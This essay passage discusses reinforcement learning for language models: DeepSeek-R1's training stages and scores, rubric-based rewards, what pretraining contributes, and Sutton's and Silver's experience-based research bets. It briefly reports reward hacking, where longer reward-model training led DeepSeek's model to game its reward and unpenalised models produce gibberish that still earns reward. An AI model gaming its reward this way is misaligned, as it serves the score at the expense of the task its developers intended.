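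DeepSeek's results at each training stage show how much of this carries over to tasks whose answers can't be checked. R1-Zero is a separate model, and the other rows are successive versions of R1. In AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, another language model judges answers to open-ended requests.

| Version | Latest training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 77.9 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
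| Dev1 | Thousands of conversational examples | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Dev3 | Examples of reasoning and of other writing | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning with checks and reward models | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

Between Dev1 and Dev2, training on checkable tasks added 15 points in mathematics. Very little of that improvement transferred to the two open-ended tests, where the score rose by about 6 points on one and fell by about 4 on the other. The large gains on those tests came at the end of training, when reward models scored open-ended answers directly. Some of those gains may reflect the choice of test, because DeepSeek built its reward model from 66,000 comparisons that its own language model made using ArenaHard's prompt format.

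DeepSeek used the reward models for only the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because using them for longer led to reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* predicts that machines will surpass people at any task a verifier can evaluate, and describes tasks without a reliable reward as an open problem.

Rubric-based rewards are meant to make such tasks checkable. Someone writes a list of criteria for each request, and a language model decides which ones an answer meets. For a question about chest pain, an answer might get 3 points for saying when to call an ambulance, 2 for asking about medication and 1 for avoiding jargon. An answer that meets the first and last criteria earns 4 of 6 points, a reward of 0.67.

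Each criterion in a rubric is easier to judge than the whole answer, and different requests can have different criteria. But a rubric can omit something important, and the model that judges the answer can make mistakes, so rubrics have the weaknesses of both hand-written rewards and reward models. They are still external rewards. Mathewson's complaint about defining a reward for each new environment would also apply to writing criteria for every request, unless a language model can write them too.

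### What pretraining contributes

Defenders can accept most of these findings. In their view, pretraining gives a model broad knowledge and a reasonable chance of success at many tasks, and training with an external reward then makes it succeed reliably. *DeepSeek-R1* takes this view, arguing that realizing a pretrained model's potential depends on hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computation.

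Critics can reply that R1-Zero's general abilities came from pretraining. The reward-is-enough hypothesis was about agents that acquire their abilities by maximising reward, and R1-Zero had acquired most of its knowledge before it received any reward. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) gives this reply some support. It finds that reinforcement learning changed which outputs a model was likely to produce, but not how it internally represented arithmetic errors.

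The reply is a good argument against reinforcement learning as a complete recipe for general intelligence, but it doesn't support critics who blame the reward's external source. Pretraining also scores a model by a fixed, hand-written rule, which is as external as the score in a video game. The rule measures how much probability the model gave to the token that a person actually wrote. Training on it produces broad knowledge because people have written about nearly everything, and predicting their text well requires knowing about those subjects.

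Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that to become generally intelligent, a model should first learn to reason by reinforcement learning and keep its knowledge in a separate memory. They think starting with pretraining on text teaches a model to exploit superficial patterns, which later reinforcement learning can't fully undo.

Researchers tested language models on easy tasks, such as sorting five items, in two obscure programming languages whose rules were explained in the prompt. The models' average scores were 12% in the first language and 29% in the second. OpenAI's o1, the only model with extensive reinforcement learning for reasoning, did much better than the others in the first language but still sorted correctly only 1% of the time. All of these models are now old, so the result is weak evidence of what current ones can do.

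The other main experiment used Go on a small, nine-by-nine board. One program learned from scratch by reinforcement learning, as AlphaZero did, while others began by imitating expert games. The from-scratch program won every game against a program trained only by imitation. It also won 66% of games against a program that had imitated experts and then trained by reinforcement learning with a mild penalty for departing from what it had learned by imitation, and 92% against one with a stronger penalty.

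The harm therefore came at least partly from the penalty. Han and colleagues expect that, without a penalty and with unlimited training, both kinds of program would end up equally good. They consider removing the penalty impractical for language models, which then start to produce gibberish that still earns rewards. R1-Zero is some evidence against that view, since DeepSeek trained it with a very small penalty and updated the reference model every 400 steps. It mixed languages but still solved difficult problems.

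Self-play also makes Go unusually easy to learn from scratch. By contrast, a language model chooses among about 40,000 tokens at each step, so there are roughly 10⁴⁶ possible ten-token answers, almost none of which would earn a reward. Han and colleagues agree that reinforcement learning from scratch is infeasible in natural language. They propose starting with artificial tasks that use few tokens and gradually enlarging the vocabulary. The main uncertainty in their plan is whether reasoning learned this way would carry over to ordinary language.

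### Two bets on experience

Two of the best-known defenders of reinforcement learning have started companies that aim to rely less on human text. Richard Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they want to build agents that never stop learning from their own experience. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations of the world. Sutton estimates that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence, and he considers having a goal central to the mind.

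David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that the company intends to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Junhyuk Oh, who helped create DiscoRL, will lead that work.

*The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) describes a talk in which Silver explained the idea before starting the company. Silver said that giving a machine the knowledge people already have doesn't answer the deepest question, which is how it can learn for itself to solve problems. Silver compared such learning to a baby exploring a room full of toys. One system Silver has worked on, AlphaProof, treats mathematics as a game and earns its reward for correct proofs.

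Neither founder's position depends on agents inventing their own rewards. A proof checker's reward is entirely external, and so are the grounded rewards that Silver and Sutton favoured in "Welcome to the Era of Experience". Their main objection to current language models is about where the models' experience comes from.

That experience may be expensive to gather. At the same event, the physicist Kyle Cranmer pointed out that every experiment on a physical system takes time and money, unlike a simulated game of Go. Silver agreed that the method isn't always suitable, and recommended it for cases where an agent can learn from small mistakes how to avoid big ones.
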